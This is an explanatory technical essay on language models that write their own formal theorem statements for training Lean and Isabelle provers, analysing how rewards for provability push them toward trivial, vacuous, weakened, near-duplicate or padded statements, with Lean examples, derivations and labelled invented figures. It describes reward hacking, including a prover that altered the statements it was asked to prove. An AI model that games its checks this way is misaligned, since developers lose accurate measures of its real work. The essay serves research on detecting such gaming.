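# Trivial and unfaithful statements in theorem provers that write their own training problems

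## How models come to write the statements they are trained on

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user writes a theorem and its proof in the program's formal language, and the program accepts or rejects the proof. Lean and Isabelle are two widely used examples. Researchers have trained language models, called provers, to write proofs in these languages. A prover needs many theorems to practice on, and mathematicians have written far fewer in formal languages than it can get through, so research groups also use language models to write theorems. The proof assistant still catches every wrong proof, but it does not judge whether a theorem was worth stating. A model that is rewarded when a prover succeeds can therefore earn its reward by writing theorems that are not worth stating.

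### A theorem in Lean

Here is a short theorem with a one-line proof:

```lean
theorem lean_workbook_36081 (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) :
    1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2 := by
  nlinarith [hx.1]
```

The statement comes from LeanWorkbook, a dataset of about 89,000 problems that a language model translated from ordinary mathematical prose. Dong and Ma (2025) use it as an example in *STP*, their paper on a prover that writes some of its own exercises.

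The hypotheses are in round brackets after the name. They say that `x` is a real number and that `x` lies between 0 and 1, an assumption labelled `hx`. The conclusion, after the colon, is that 1 + x² is at most (1 + x)². The hypotheses and conclusion together make up the formal statement, which exists before anyone has a proof of it. Everything after `:= by` is the proof. `nlinarith` is a tactic, a small program that looks for an arithmetical argument, and `hx.1` supplies the first half of the assumption, 0 ≤ x. The inequality holds because the right-hand side expands to 1 + 2x + x², which exceeds the left-hand side by 2x, and 2x is not negative. The other half of the assumption, x ≤ 1, is not needed, but Lean still accepts the proof because a statement may include unnecessary hypotheses.

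### What the checker certifies

A small component called the kernel does the checking. The tactic produces a fully explicit proof term, and the kernel's only job is to check that term. According to the Lean reference manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. A successful check makes it certain only that the proof establishes the statement, given the definitions the statement uses. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls this point the trust boundary. The main thing outside it is whether the formal statement matches the problem that someone had in mind.

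A formal statement can differ from its intended meaning because of how a term is defined. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a toy example in which a library defines `IsPrime(p)` to mean that p is prime and greater than 3. A user can then correctly prove that every such p leaves remainder 1 or 5 on division by 6, but a reader who assumes `IsPrime` has its usual meaning will wrongly conclude that this holds for 2 and 3. Types can also change what a statement means. If the translator declares n a natural number in a problem about all positive integers, the formal version also includes n = 0. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

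Worse, the hypotheses can contradict one another, and then any conclusion follows from them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in an earlier version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, where a badly encoded minimality condition made a problem's hypotheses impossible to satisfy, so a trivial proof by contradiction solved it. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, their automatic checkers raised 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. Several versions are copies or ports of one another, so the counts do not give an error rate. Still, researchers use these statements to score provers, and presumably prepared them more carefully than most training data.

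The kernel also does not check whether a statement is interesting. It checks a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 by the same rules as a proof of a new theorem.

For a single paper, careful reading can establish that the formal statements match the intended results. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an AI assistant helped write the Lean code, the authors reviewed the statements and compared them with the original results, and the kernel checked the proofs. Training sets now contain tens of millions of statements, too many for anyone to read.

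### How a prover learns from accepted proofs

Provers fail a lot, so their developers sample many attempts at each statement. The fraction that the proof assistant accepts is the statement's pass rate:

$$\hat{P}(s) = \frac{\text{accepted attempts at } s}{\text{all attempts at } s}$$

A pass rate depends on both the statement and the prover, so it changes as the prover improves. It is also an estimate, which Dong and Ma base on 32 sampled proofs per statement in each round. If the prover could prove a statement one time in a hundred, it would fail all 32 attempts in about 72% of rounds (0.99 to the power 32). A related figure, pass@k, is the share of statements in a set for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

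Provers usually learn from accepted proofs through expert iteration, which repeatedly samples outputs from a model, keeps those that pass a check, and retrains the model on them. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method for the board game Hex. A neural network proposed moves quickly, a slower tree search used the proposals to find better moves, and the network then learned to imitate the search, which made the next search stronger. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied expert iteration to Lean. In each round, the model searched for proofs of every statement in a fixed set, Lean rejected the failures, and the team fine-tuned the model on the successes of all rounds so far. Eight rounds on about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library, raised the share of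 held-out library theorems that the model proved in one attempt from 56.3% to 62.6%. Expert iteration also outperformed searching without retraining at equal compute.

Later systems use the same method at a larger scale. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) sampled 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements, kept one accepted proof per solved statement, retrained the base model on them, and repeated the process. Sampling took 64 GPUs six hours per round, and one pass of training took four GPUs about twelve hours, so attempting the statements used roughly eight times as many GPU-hours as one pass of training.

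Expert iteration is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose reward subtracts one point for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and its network trains on both successful proofs and successful disproofs. The developers filter out failed attempts, so, as in expert iteration, a statement with no accepted proof or disproof contributes nothing to the prover's training.

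### Why the supply of statements runs short

Because of that last fact, a fixed collection of statements becomes less useful as training continues. The prover soon learns to prove the easy ones and then learns little more from them, while it keeps failing on the rest.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, ran expert iteration on an expanded edition of LeanWorkbook, using 21,364 CPU days for the search. They proved or disproved 14,075 statements, 17.0% of the total, which took 331 CPU days. The other 21,033 days, 98.5% of the compute, went to 68,200 statements that stayed open. The search used an average of about 34 minutes of CPU time for each settled statement and more than seven hours for each open one.

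Dong and Ma cite the 98.5% and add a count from their own experiments in Isabelle. At a checkpoint where their prover had proved 11.4% of LeanWorkbook, translated into Isabelle, it made 2.5 million attempts on the 79,000 statements still unproved. Of these attempts, 131 succeeded, or about one in 19,000. Fine-tuning on so few proofs had almost no effect. The same prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures that a model had written for it.

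Some of the contrast has little to do with difficulty. Dong and Ma had switched off Isabelle's strongest automatic tactics to save compute, which lowers the success count. They also examined 20 unproved LeanWorkbook statements by hand and judged 13 of them unprovable, for instance because the original problem had left out an assumption. If that sample is representative, much of the effort went into statements that could not be proved. Of the 20 translations, 16 were accurate, so better translation alone would not have fixed the unprovable statements.

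People could write more formal statements, but the work is slow and needs experts, so the supply is small. AlphaProof's main training set contained about 3,500 problems that humans had formalized and some 80 million that a model had formalized. Dong and Ma argue that a model is unlikely to learn college-level proof techniques from high-school problems alone, so a prover that has exhausted its collection needs harder statements. This argument would apply even to a large collection, but they do not test it directly.

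In 2022, Polu and colleagues found that expert iteration worked in their experiments as long as the statements varied enough in difficulty. They suggested that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to generating suitable sets of statements. They had collected one such set by hand and produced another with a purpose-built inequality generator, and they named machine translation from informal mathematics as a possible future source.

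### Translation and invention

A language model can supply statements either as an autoformalizer, which translates problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean or Isabelle, or as a conjecturer, which writes new statements that have no informal original.

AlphaProof's developers used translation on a large scale. Experts formalized about 2,500 problems by hand, and the developers fine-tuned a Gemini model on these and on material derived from them. The resulting autoformalizer turned roughly 1 million informal problems into 80 million Lean statements, because the developers sampled many translations of each problem in the hope that at least one would be right. Quite a few translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the autoformalizer correctly translated 60% of a test set of 50 Olympiad problems when it had one attempt at each. Hubert and colleagues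 used the wrong translations anyway, reasoning that a statement that doesn't match its source is still a well-formed problem that the prover can try to prove or disprove. This is a fair point about training a prover, but it doesn't guarantee that the prover learns as much from wrong translations as it would from correct ones.

Models that invent statements usually start from known ones. Dong and Ma's conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. Given the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² from the start of this section, it proposed that 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every integer n ≥ 1 and the same range of x. The new statement is harder than the original, but much the same technique proves it. Over its Lean run, the system generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. AlphaProof can also invent statements when ordinary search fails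 to solve a problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, and the prover trains on the variants and the original until it proves the original or the compute runs out.

An autoformalizer translates informal statements into formal ones, so its output can be unfaithful, meaning that it differs in meaning from its source. In principle, someone could check this by comparing the two. A conjecture that a model invents has no source to compare it with, so the only things to check are whether it is true and whether proving it is useful.

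### Where the idea came from

The thought that one learner should set tasks for another is older than its use in mathematics. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split one agent into two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice acts in a simulated environment, such as a maze with a door and a light switch, and then stops. Bob must either undo what she did or repeat it. If Alice takes time $t_A$ and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

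$$R_B = -\gamma t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. Bob wants to be quick. Alice gains when Bob is slow but pays for her own time, so her best move is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. As Bob improves she has to find harder ones, and a curriculum emerges without anyone designing it.

Theorem proving is not naturally a contest, because a prover works through a list of statements and has no opponent. *Designing Game of Theorems* (Nagashima, 2019) proposed a way to make it one. Two versions of a prover work towards the same hard conjecture, such as Goldbach's, and each collects the intermediate goals it proves along the way. Each then tries to prove the goals the other collected. The version that first proved a goal assigns it a value, estimated from the goal's importance in the search. The version with the higher total wins and is mutated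 to produce the next pair. The paper proposed this design but reported no experiments.

In both schemes, the task-setter has already done the task. Alice sets a task by performing it, and Nagashima's provers exchange only goals that one of them has proved. But a conjecturer only writes down a statement, which may be false. The easiest evidence to get that it is true is a proof from the prover, so the conjecturer's reward depends on the prover's success.

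### The loop, and where the writer gets paid

With a model supplying the statements, one round of training runs as follows.

1. The writer, which may be an autoformalizer or a conjecturer, produces formal statements.
2. The prover samples a number of proofs for each statement.
3. The proof assistant checks every proof, which gives each statement a pass rate.
4. The training program updates the prover on accepted proofs.
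5. The training program updates the writer, or filters its output, according to some measure of how good the statements were.

Only step 5 rewards the writer. If the measure favours a statement because the prover succeeded on it, the system has a provability reward. This reward need not be an explicit numerical score. A developer who retrains the autoformalizer on only the translations that a prover proved is also selecting for provability. Dong and Ma's conjecturer has a provability reward with an upper limit, since it trains on conjectures that the prover proved at least once but not often.

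The AlphaProof team improved its autoformalizer on problems that already had an expert translation, and kept a new translation when a low-compute version of the prover could show it was equivalent to the expert's. Acceptance still depended on the prover's success, but the prover had to establish equivalence rather than prove the translated statement itself, so a translation gained no advantage from being easy to prove. The method requires expert translations, which do not exist for most informal problems and cannot exist for invented conjectures.

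## What a provability reward pays for

Suppose that a writer earns, for every statement it produces, that statement's pass rate. This is the plainest provability reward, and a little algebra is enough to find the writer that earns the most. Let $\pi(s)$ be the probability that the writer produces statement $s$, and let $p(s)$ be the chance that one attempt by the prover succeeds. The writer's average reward is

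$$J(\pi) = \sum_s \pi(s)\,p(s).$$

No pass rate exceeds 1, so the average cannot exceed 1 either, and it equals 1 only if the writer never produces a statement on which the prover sometimes fails. The best writer therefore puts all its probability on statements with $p(s) = 1$. Here is one of them:

```lean
theorem t : True := trivial
```

`True` is a proposition that holds by definition, and `trivial` is its proof. An autoformalizer could return this theorem for every problem and get the full reward, because the problem does not appear in $J$.

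Language models in general behave this way when trained only to maximise reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising average reward moves all of a model's probability onto the highest-scoring outputs, even if the reward measures quality perfectly. A pass rate does not measure quality, so a model trained on it also concentrates on the wrong outputs.

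The reward doesn't specifically favour `True`, though. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when outputs score either 0 or 1, every distribution over the outputs that score 1 earns the maximum expected reward. A writer that produces only `True` therefore earns as much reward as one that produces thousands of different faithful but easy statements. The reward penalises any statement that the prover sometimes fails to prove, and those are the statements the prover can still learn from.

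### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often restrain a model in training by penalising it for drifting away from the model they started with. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting writer. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_s \pi(s)\,\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_0(s)},$$

which is zero when the two writers agree and grows as $\pi$ shifts towards statements that $\pi_0$ rarely produced. Training now maximises $J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting writer hardly ever wrote `True`, one might expect the penalty to keep it rare.

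*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Differentiate the objective with respect to $\pi(s)$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the result to zero:

$$p(s) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_0(s)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(s)$ gives

$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(s)\,e^{\,p(s)/\beta},$$

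where $Z$ makes the total equal 1. Each statement keeps its prior, meaning its probability under the starting writer, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its pass rate.

An illustration with made-up numbers shows how large that factor can be. Assume that the writer has only two statements to choose between for some problem, that pass rates stay fixed, and that training reaches the optimum exactly. The trivial statement has a prior of 1% and a pass rate of 1. The faithful one has a prior of 99% and a pass rate of 0.05, because the problem is hard. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two weights before normalisation are

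$$0.01 \times e^{10} \approx 220.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99 \times e^{0.5} \approx 1.63,$$

so the trivial statement ends with 220.3 / 221.9, or about 99.3%, of the probability.

A stronger penalty would change the outcome. In the same example, the trivial statement ends with 54% at $\beta = 0.2$, 6% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 2.5% at $\beta = 1$. The faithful statement keeps its majority if $\beta$ is above about 0.21. But the penalty limits the size of a change whether or not the change is an improvement. At $\beta = 1$, a correct translation that the prover always proves would gain just as little relative to a garbled one that it proves 5% of the time.

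Papers differ on how well the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it does, in the sense that the optimum gives some probability to every output the starting model could produce. This is correct, and the faithful statement in the example keeps a probability of 0.7%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the average-reward objective itself as the source of the pressure toward collapse and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning, which fits the numbers above better.

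Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum in the ideal case approaches the starting model restricted to full-scoring outputs, in their original proportions. A statement writer would then produce faithful statements that the prover always proves as often relative to `True` as before, but would stop producing those it does not always prove. He argues that a real network, which usually cannot represent that distribution exactly, tends to concentrate on a few outputs instead, though his demonstration is a toy experiment.

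He also notes that some recent work recommends dropping the penalty. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained an autoformalizer without it. In a test run that rewarded any statement that compiled, even without a proof, their model collapsed to producing one irrelevant statement.

### Selection does the same without a reward

Retraining the writer on only the statements that the prover proved creates the same pressure. Suppose that the prover makes one attempt at each statement and the developer keeps the statement if the attempt succeeds. A statement then survives with probability $p(s)$, and a writer that reproduces the surviving mix exactly has

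$$\pi_{t+1}(s) = \frac{\pi_t(s)\,p(s)}{\sum_{s'} \pi_t(s')\,p(s')}.$$

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes selection and retraining in general as a multiplicative boost followed by normalisation.

In a second illustration, also with invented numbers, 1% of the writer's statements are trivial at the start and always pass. The other 99% are faithful, and each has a pass rate of 0.3. Pass rates stay fixed, and each round trains the writer only on the statements that passed in that round. Out of 1,000 statements in the first round, all 10 trivial ones pass, along with about 297 of the 990 faithful ones, so the trivial share rises to 3.3%. It reaches 10% after the second round, 27% after the third, about 55% after the fourth and 93% after the sixth.

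Repeated selection is equivalent to the penalised optimisation. After $t$ rounds, a statement's weight is $\pi_0(s)\,p(s)^t$, which equals $\pi_0(s)\,e^{\,t \log p(s)}$. So $t$ rounds of selection produce the same writer as maximising the logarithm of the pass rate with a penalty of strength $\beta = 1/t$, and each extra round weakens the penalty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) establishes this correspondence for models retrained on samples that users picked from a large pool. It also proves that repeated selection converges to the starting distribution restricted to the highest reward level, so the distribution stops changing only when every remaining output has the same reward.

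The illustration's result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the prover's pass rate on the faithful statements rises from 0.3 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 over the four rounds, the trivial share reaches only about 22%. If half of every training set is a fresh sample of the writer's original output, the trivial share levels off near 30%. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that when reference data is mixed into each round, the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference, although its expected reward still rises above the starting level.

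The number of attempts matters most, but extra attempts help moderately hard statements much more than the hardest ones. If a developer keeps a statement when any of 16 attempts succeeds, 99.7% of statements with a pass rate of 0.3 are retained, and the trivial share is roughly 1% after four rounds. The same rule keeps only 15% of statements with a pass rate of 0.01, and none that the prover cannot prove.

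### What the pressure finds

`True` is the extreme case, and any sensible filter would remove it. Other degenerate statements look more like mathematics. Take this sentence as the source: the square of every odd integer leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. A faithful Lean version is

```lean
theorem odd_sq (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := sorry
```

where `%` takes the remainder and `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has supplied yet.

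A trivial statement can keep all the vocabulary of the source:

```lean
theorem odd_sq_trivial (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : n ^ 2 = n ^ 2 := rfl
```

`rfl` proves that a thing equals itself. Whether a statement is trivial depends on the prover, and `odd_sq` will become trivial once the prover can reliably handle remainders. A practical test is whether Lean's automation closes the goal unaided. *ImProver 2* (2026), on training models to improve existing proofs, filters out intermediate goals that a single call to a tactic such as `simp`, `ring` or `aesop` closes. *AIProver* (2026) applies a similar test to translations and scores a statement that automation closes the same as an empty file. This rule is weak when the source really is that easy, so the translating agent is instructed to state such a source faithfully anyway.

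Vacuous statements have hypotheses that nothing satisfies:

```lean
theorem odd_sq_vacuous (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) (h' : n % 2 = 0) :
    n ^ 2 % 8 = 5 := by
  exfalso
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  omega
```

The conclusion is wrong for every odd number, but no integer is both odd and even, so the proof discards the conclusion (`exfalso`) and derives a contradiction from the hypotheses. Real cases can be far harder to spot. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe one from their translation of a reference work on mathematical functions. The source lists the zeros of a function in one quarter of the complex plane by increasing absolute value. The Lean version listed them all by increasing real part. No such list exists, because the function has zeros in that quarter with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none has the smallest real part. Every language-model judge in their comparison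 accepted the translation, and the proof compiled. Mei and Douglas found the fault by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking that the proof still worked.

A weakened statement says something true about the right subject but less than the source says:

```lean
theorem odd_sq_weak : ∃ n : ℤ, Odd n ∧ n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 :=
  ⟨1, odd_one, by norm_num⟩
```

When "every odd integer" becomes "some odd integer", the number 1 is enough to prove the statement. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar example. For a problem whose answer is 129, a model wrote that some n is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which leaves out the condition that made 129 the answer. All six audited statements of this type were unfaithful. The paper estimates that only about 43% of the statements with proofs were faithful, but the estimate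 is based on 45 examples and a single annotator.

At the far end, the statement has lost contact with its source altogether:

```lean
theorem odd_sq_unrelated : (2 : ℤ) + 2 = 4 := by norm_num
```

Lean's conventions can weaken a statement even when the translation looks exact. For example, one problem is to prove that a² + b² − 2ab is never negative when a and b are natural numbers. The intended proof uses the fact that the expression equals (a − b)².

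```lean
theorem diff_nonneg (a b : ℕ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 - 2 * a * b ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below 0, so the proof needs no idea at all. Division has a similar trap. Lean's library sets x / 0 equal to 0, which makes the following a theorem, although no number has reciprocal 0 in ordinary mathematics:

```lean
theorem recip_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
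```

Weakened and misdirected statements probably outnumber vacuous and false ones by a wide margin. *ProofPatch* (2026) mechanically tested labelled Lean statements for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and removable hypotheses. The tests for counterexamples and contradictions flagged 47 statements, of which 45 were unfaithful. Even with the test for removable hypotheses included, they caught at most 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, with a misplaced quantifier or an unintended domain. These errors could be detected only by comparing the statements with the informal text.

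Near-duplicates repeat a theorem that the prover already knows:

```lean
theorem odd_sq_again (m : ℤ) (h : Odd m) : 1 = m ^ 2 % 8 :=
  (odd_sq m h).symm
```

This renames a variable and swaps the two sides of the equation. A prover that has just trained on `odd_sq` will almost certainly prove it. *ImProver 2* discards goals that merely restate the goal they came from and treats them as a form of reward hacking.

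Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show why counting proved theorems does not help. They model mathematics as a network in which two theorems are neighbours if every prover of a given type succeeds on them at nearly the same rate. If the network is well enough connected and provers generalise as the model assumes, a conjecturer that just steps from known theorems to random neighbours makes the number of provable theorems grow exponentially. But these theorems may be closely related, such as increasingly elaborate arithmetic problems. In the paper's example, two provers each know six theorems, but one prover's theorems lie in a single cluster and the other's are spread over two. The second prover has more new theorems within one step, even though both have the same count.

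Complexity inflation adds material without adding an idea:

```lean
theorem odd_sq_inflated (n m : ℤ) (hn : Odd n) (hm : Odd m) :
    (n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 ∨ n = m + 7) ∧ (m ^ 2 % 8 = 1 ∨ m ^ 3 = n) :=
  ⟨Or.inl (odd_sq n hn), Or.inl (odd_sq m hm)⟩
```

The symbols ∨ and ∧ mean "or" and "and". The proof applies `odd_sq` twice and ignores the alternatives. A plain pass-rate reward does not favour such padding, which only gives the prover more chances to fail. Padding helps a conjecturer when the reward excludes statements that are too easy, as it does for Dong and Ma's conjecturer. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) blame conjectures of this sort for the plateaus in long self-play runs.

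### What a translator can get wrong and what an inventor can

Since only an autoformalizer has a source, the same Lean text can be a different fault depending on who wrote it.

| Statement | From an autoformalizer | From a conjecturer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Unfaithful, unless the source is just as easy | Possible, and true to its own meaning |
| Vacuous | Possible, usually through a wrong type or an extra hypothesis | Possible |
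| Weakened or unrelated | Possible | No source to depart from, though it can stray from the theorem it started from |
| Near-duplicate | Mostly limited by the list of sources | Possible without limit |
| Inflated | Possible, but the additions usually make it unfaithful too | Possible without limit |

Translating "show that some number has reciprocal 0" as `recip_zero` turns a false claim into a theorem, whereas the same statement proposed as a conjecture is merely a trivial fact about Lean's definition of division.

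### Errors that nobody optimised for

Degenerate statements can also arise without a reward. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) reports that agents in simple autoformalization set-ups sometimes formalized something other than the intended theorem, and that strict checking of the Lean code did not prevent it. These mistakes happen because translation is hard. Some make the statement easier to prove, and others make it harder to prove or false.

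*Fyan* (2026) describes a Lean translation that is false because it leaves out the requirement that a domain be connected, or all in one piece. On a domain in two pieces, a function with zero derivative can take a different value on each piece, so it need not be constant. No prover will prove a false statement, so selection by proof removes errors like this. There can be many such errors. Bailey and colleagues sampled 5,000 machine-translated problems and removed those that a language model judged unprovable because of a formalization error, which left 3,323.

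Selection by proof therefore removes some bad translations, but it can still increase the share of unfaithful ones among those that remain. Suppose 80% of translations are faithful with a pass rate of 0.3, 10% contain an error that makes them false, and 10% contain an error that makes them trivial. After one proof attempt at each, 24 faithful statements and 10 trivial ones survive out of every 100. The filter has removed half of the errors, but the unfaithful share has risen from 20% to 29%.

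If the writer stays fixed, the next batch will contain the same errors in the same proportions. If the developer retrains the writer on the surviving statements, it learns to repeat the accidental translation errors that helped them survive. A model can learn this kind of behavior quickly. *GAR* (2025) trained a prover that could alter the statement while correcting its own proof. In a run without a penalty for alterations, the prover began simplifying the statements, and by the fourth training step it had modified 74% of them at least once. With the penalty, the figure stayed below 40%. These figures include harmless changes, and the prover made the changes rather than a separate writer, but the reward for a successful proof created the same kind of incentive.

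### The case for easy statements

A weak prover needs easy statements because it learns nothing from those it never proves. Bailey and colleagues justify self-play on the grounds that simpler related problems can bridge the gap between what the prover can do and the problems it has not solved. When a prover's pass rates are mostly near zero, a writer helps by moving from statements with a pass rate of 0.01 to statements with a pass rate of 0.3, and a provability reward encourages this.

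The provability reward keeps rising even as statements become too easy to be useful for training. Some reinforcement learning methods, including the one that Huang and colleagues use for their autoformalizer, compare each attempt's reward with the average for its group. When such a method trains a prover on a statement that the prover always proves, every attempt's reward equals the average, so the update is zero. At pass rate $p$, the variance of a single attempt's outcome is $p(1-p)$, which roughly measures how much attempts differ. This variance is highest at a pass rate of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, whereas the provability reward is highest at 1. In expert iteration, accepted proofs of easy statements enter the training set, but they mostly repeat what the prover already does.

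The objection also doesn't apply to every easy statement. A prover that cannot yet handle remainders may learn something from `odd_sq_weak`, which at least requires it to give an example, but it learns nothing about remainders from `True` or `odd_sq_trivial`. A statement that was good practice when the prover's pass rate was 0.3 brings the writer more than three times as much reward once the prover has mastered it.

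## Autoformalized statements kept because a prover can prove them

Keeping only the statements a prover can prove matters even when the autoformalizer isn't trained on the result. If a developer translates many problems, runs a prover on all of them and trains the prover on what it proves, the share of unfaithful statements among those proved can be very different from the share among all the translations.

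### How selection changes the mix

Suppose a prover makes one attempt at each of 1,000 translations. In this invented example, 700 are faithful, 200 contain an error that makes them false, and 100 contain an error that makes them easy. We compare two cases, one where the problems are of ordinary difficulty and one where they are hard.

| Translations | Number | Pass rate, ordinary problems | Proved | Pass rate, hard problems | Proved |
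|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 700 | 30% | 210 | 5% | 35 |
| False | 200 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Unfaithful but easy | 100 | 95% | 95 | 95% | 95 |
| Unfaithful share of the proved set | | | 31% | | 73% |

Before selection, 30% of the translations were unfaithful. Keeping only the statements the prover can prove hardly changes that share on the ordinary problems, but raises it to nearly three quarters on the hard ones. With these numbers, selection lowers the share only if the prover can prove more than about 32% of the faithful statements.

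The hard case depends on the assumption that an error that makes a statement easy does so no matter how hard the original problem was. This is plausible for many of the weakened statements in the previous section, whose proofs bypass the difficulty of the original problem.

Further attempts help if each faithful statement has a pass rate of 5%. With 16 attempts at each, the prover would prove about 56% of them, and the unfaithful share would drop to 20%. But a 5% average can also mean that the prover reliably proves one faithful statement in twenty and can't prove the others. Then extra attempts add no faithful statements, and the unfaithful share stays near 74%. Collections of hard problems probably fall between these two cases.

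Hard problems may also be harder to translate. Hubert and colleagues had Lean experts grade AlphaProof's autoformalizer on 50 Olympiad problems, and it correctly translated 81.3% of the algebra problems, 76.9% of the number theory problems and 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof's proof rates were also lowest in combinatorics. With its largest compute budget, it proved 72.6% of the algebra problems in a collection of past Olympiad problems, 75.7% in number theory and 20.3% in combinatorics. If only a third of the translations in the table's hard case were faithful, with the errors split between false and easy statements as before, about 93% of the proved statements would be unfaithful. Nobody measured that share directly here, but the two conditions that make the bias severe, poor translation and low proof rates, do seem to occur together.

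### Faithful translations of faulty problems

The table treats every faithful translation as provable, but some are not. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved LeanWorkbook statements by hand and found that 16 were accurate translations but only 7 were provable. At least 9 were therefore accurate translations of problems that cannot be proved as written.

Discarding these statements does no harm, since they are useless as proof targets. But because of them, a developer cannot infer the translator's error rate from the number of false statements.

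They also limit what any prover can achieve. Dong and Ma's prover had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. If 7 in 20 of the remaining statements are provable, a perfect prover would reach about 53.5%. Because the sample had only 20 statements, their 95% interval for this ceiling is wide, from 38.7% to 68.5%.

The hand check covered only unproved statements, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of the proved ones are unfaithful. Translations with errors that make them easy to prove would end up among the proved statements.

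### Proving the negation

A prover can remove some bad statements before training. An early example is DeepSeek-Prover, a 2024 system from DeepSeek that trained on translated competition problems. It searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and stopped when it found either. This reduced the compute used on false statements, because the prover didn't have to reach its search limit before moving on.

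Suppose the source says that the square of every whole number greater than 1 exceeds the number itself, and the translator leaves out "greater than 1":

```lean
theorem sq_gt (n : ℕ) : n ^ 2 > n := sorry

theorem not_sq_gt : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, n ^ 2 > n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 1) (by norm_num)
```

The first statement is false, since 1² is not greater than 1. The second is its negation, and its proof uses n = 1 as a counterexample. Once a prover finds this proof, the developer can safely drop the original.

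To catch statements that fail only in some cases, the developer has to negate the whole claim, including "for every n". AlphaProof's Lean environment does this by moving all the hypotheses back into the statement before negating it. A simpler version of the test keeps the variable and the hypotheses in place and negates only the conclusion. For `sq_gt`, that gives "n² is not greater than n, for every n", which is also false because 2² is greater than 2, so the test would not flag `sq_gt`.

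Even with the right negation, the test works only when the prover can find the disproof. Hubert and colleagues measured how often AlphaProof could do this on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad that asked contestants to find an answer and prove it correct. A language model proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem, and inserting a wrong answer into the Lean statement made the statement false. AlphaProof then searched for up to ten minutes to refute each candidate. It disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6, the hardest problem of the competition, which five contestants solved.

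These were wrong answers rather than wrong translations, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, a strong prover failed to rule out 93% of the false statements about Problem 6, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to clean a set of hard problems this way.

### Deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses

The negation test cannot remove vacuous statements, however strong the prover is. These statements are true because their hypotheses can never all hold, so their negations are false and have no proof.

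DeepSeek-Prover had a separate test for this. It kept the hypotheses, replaced the conclusion with `False`, and attempted a proof, as here for `odd_sq_vacuous` from the previous section:

```lean
theorem odd_sq_vacuous_test (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) (h' : n % 2 = 0) :
    False := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  omega
```

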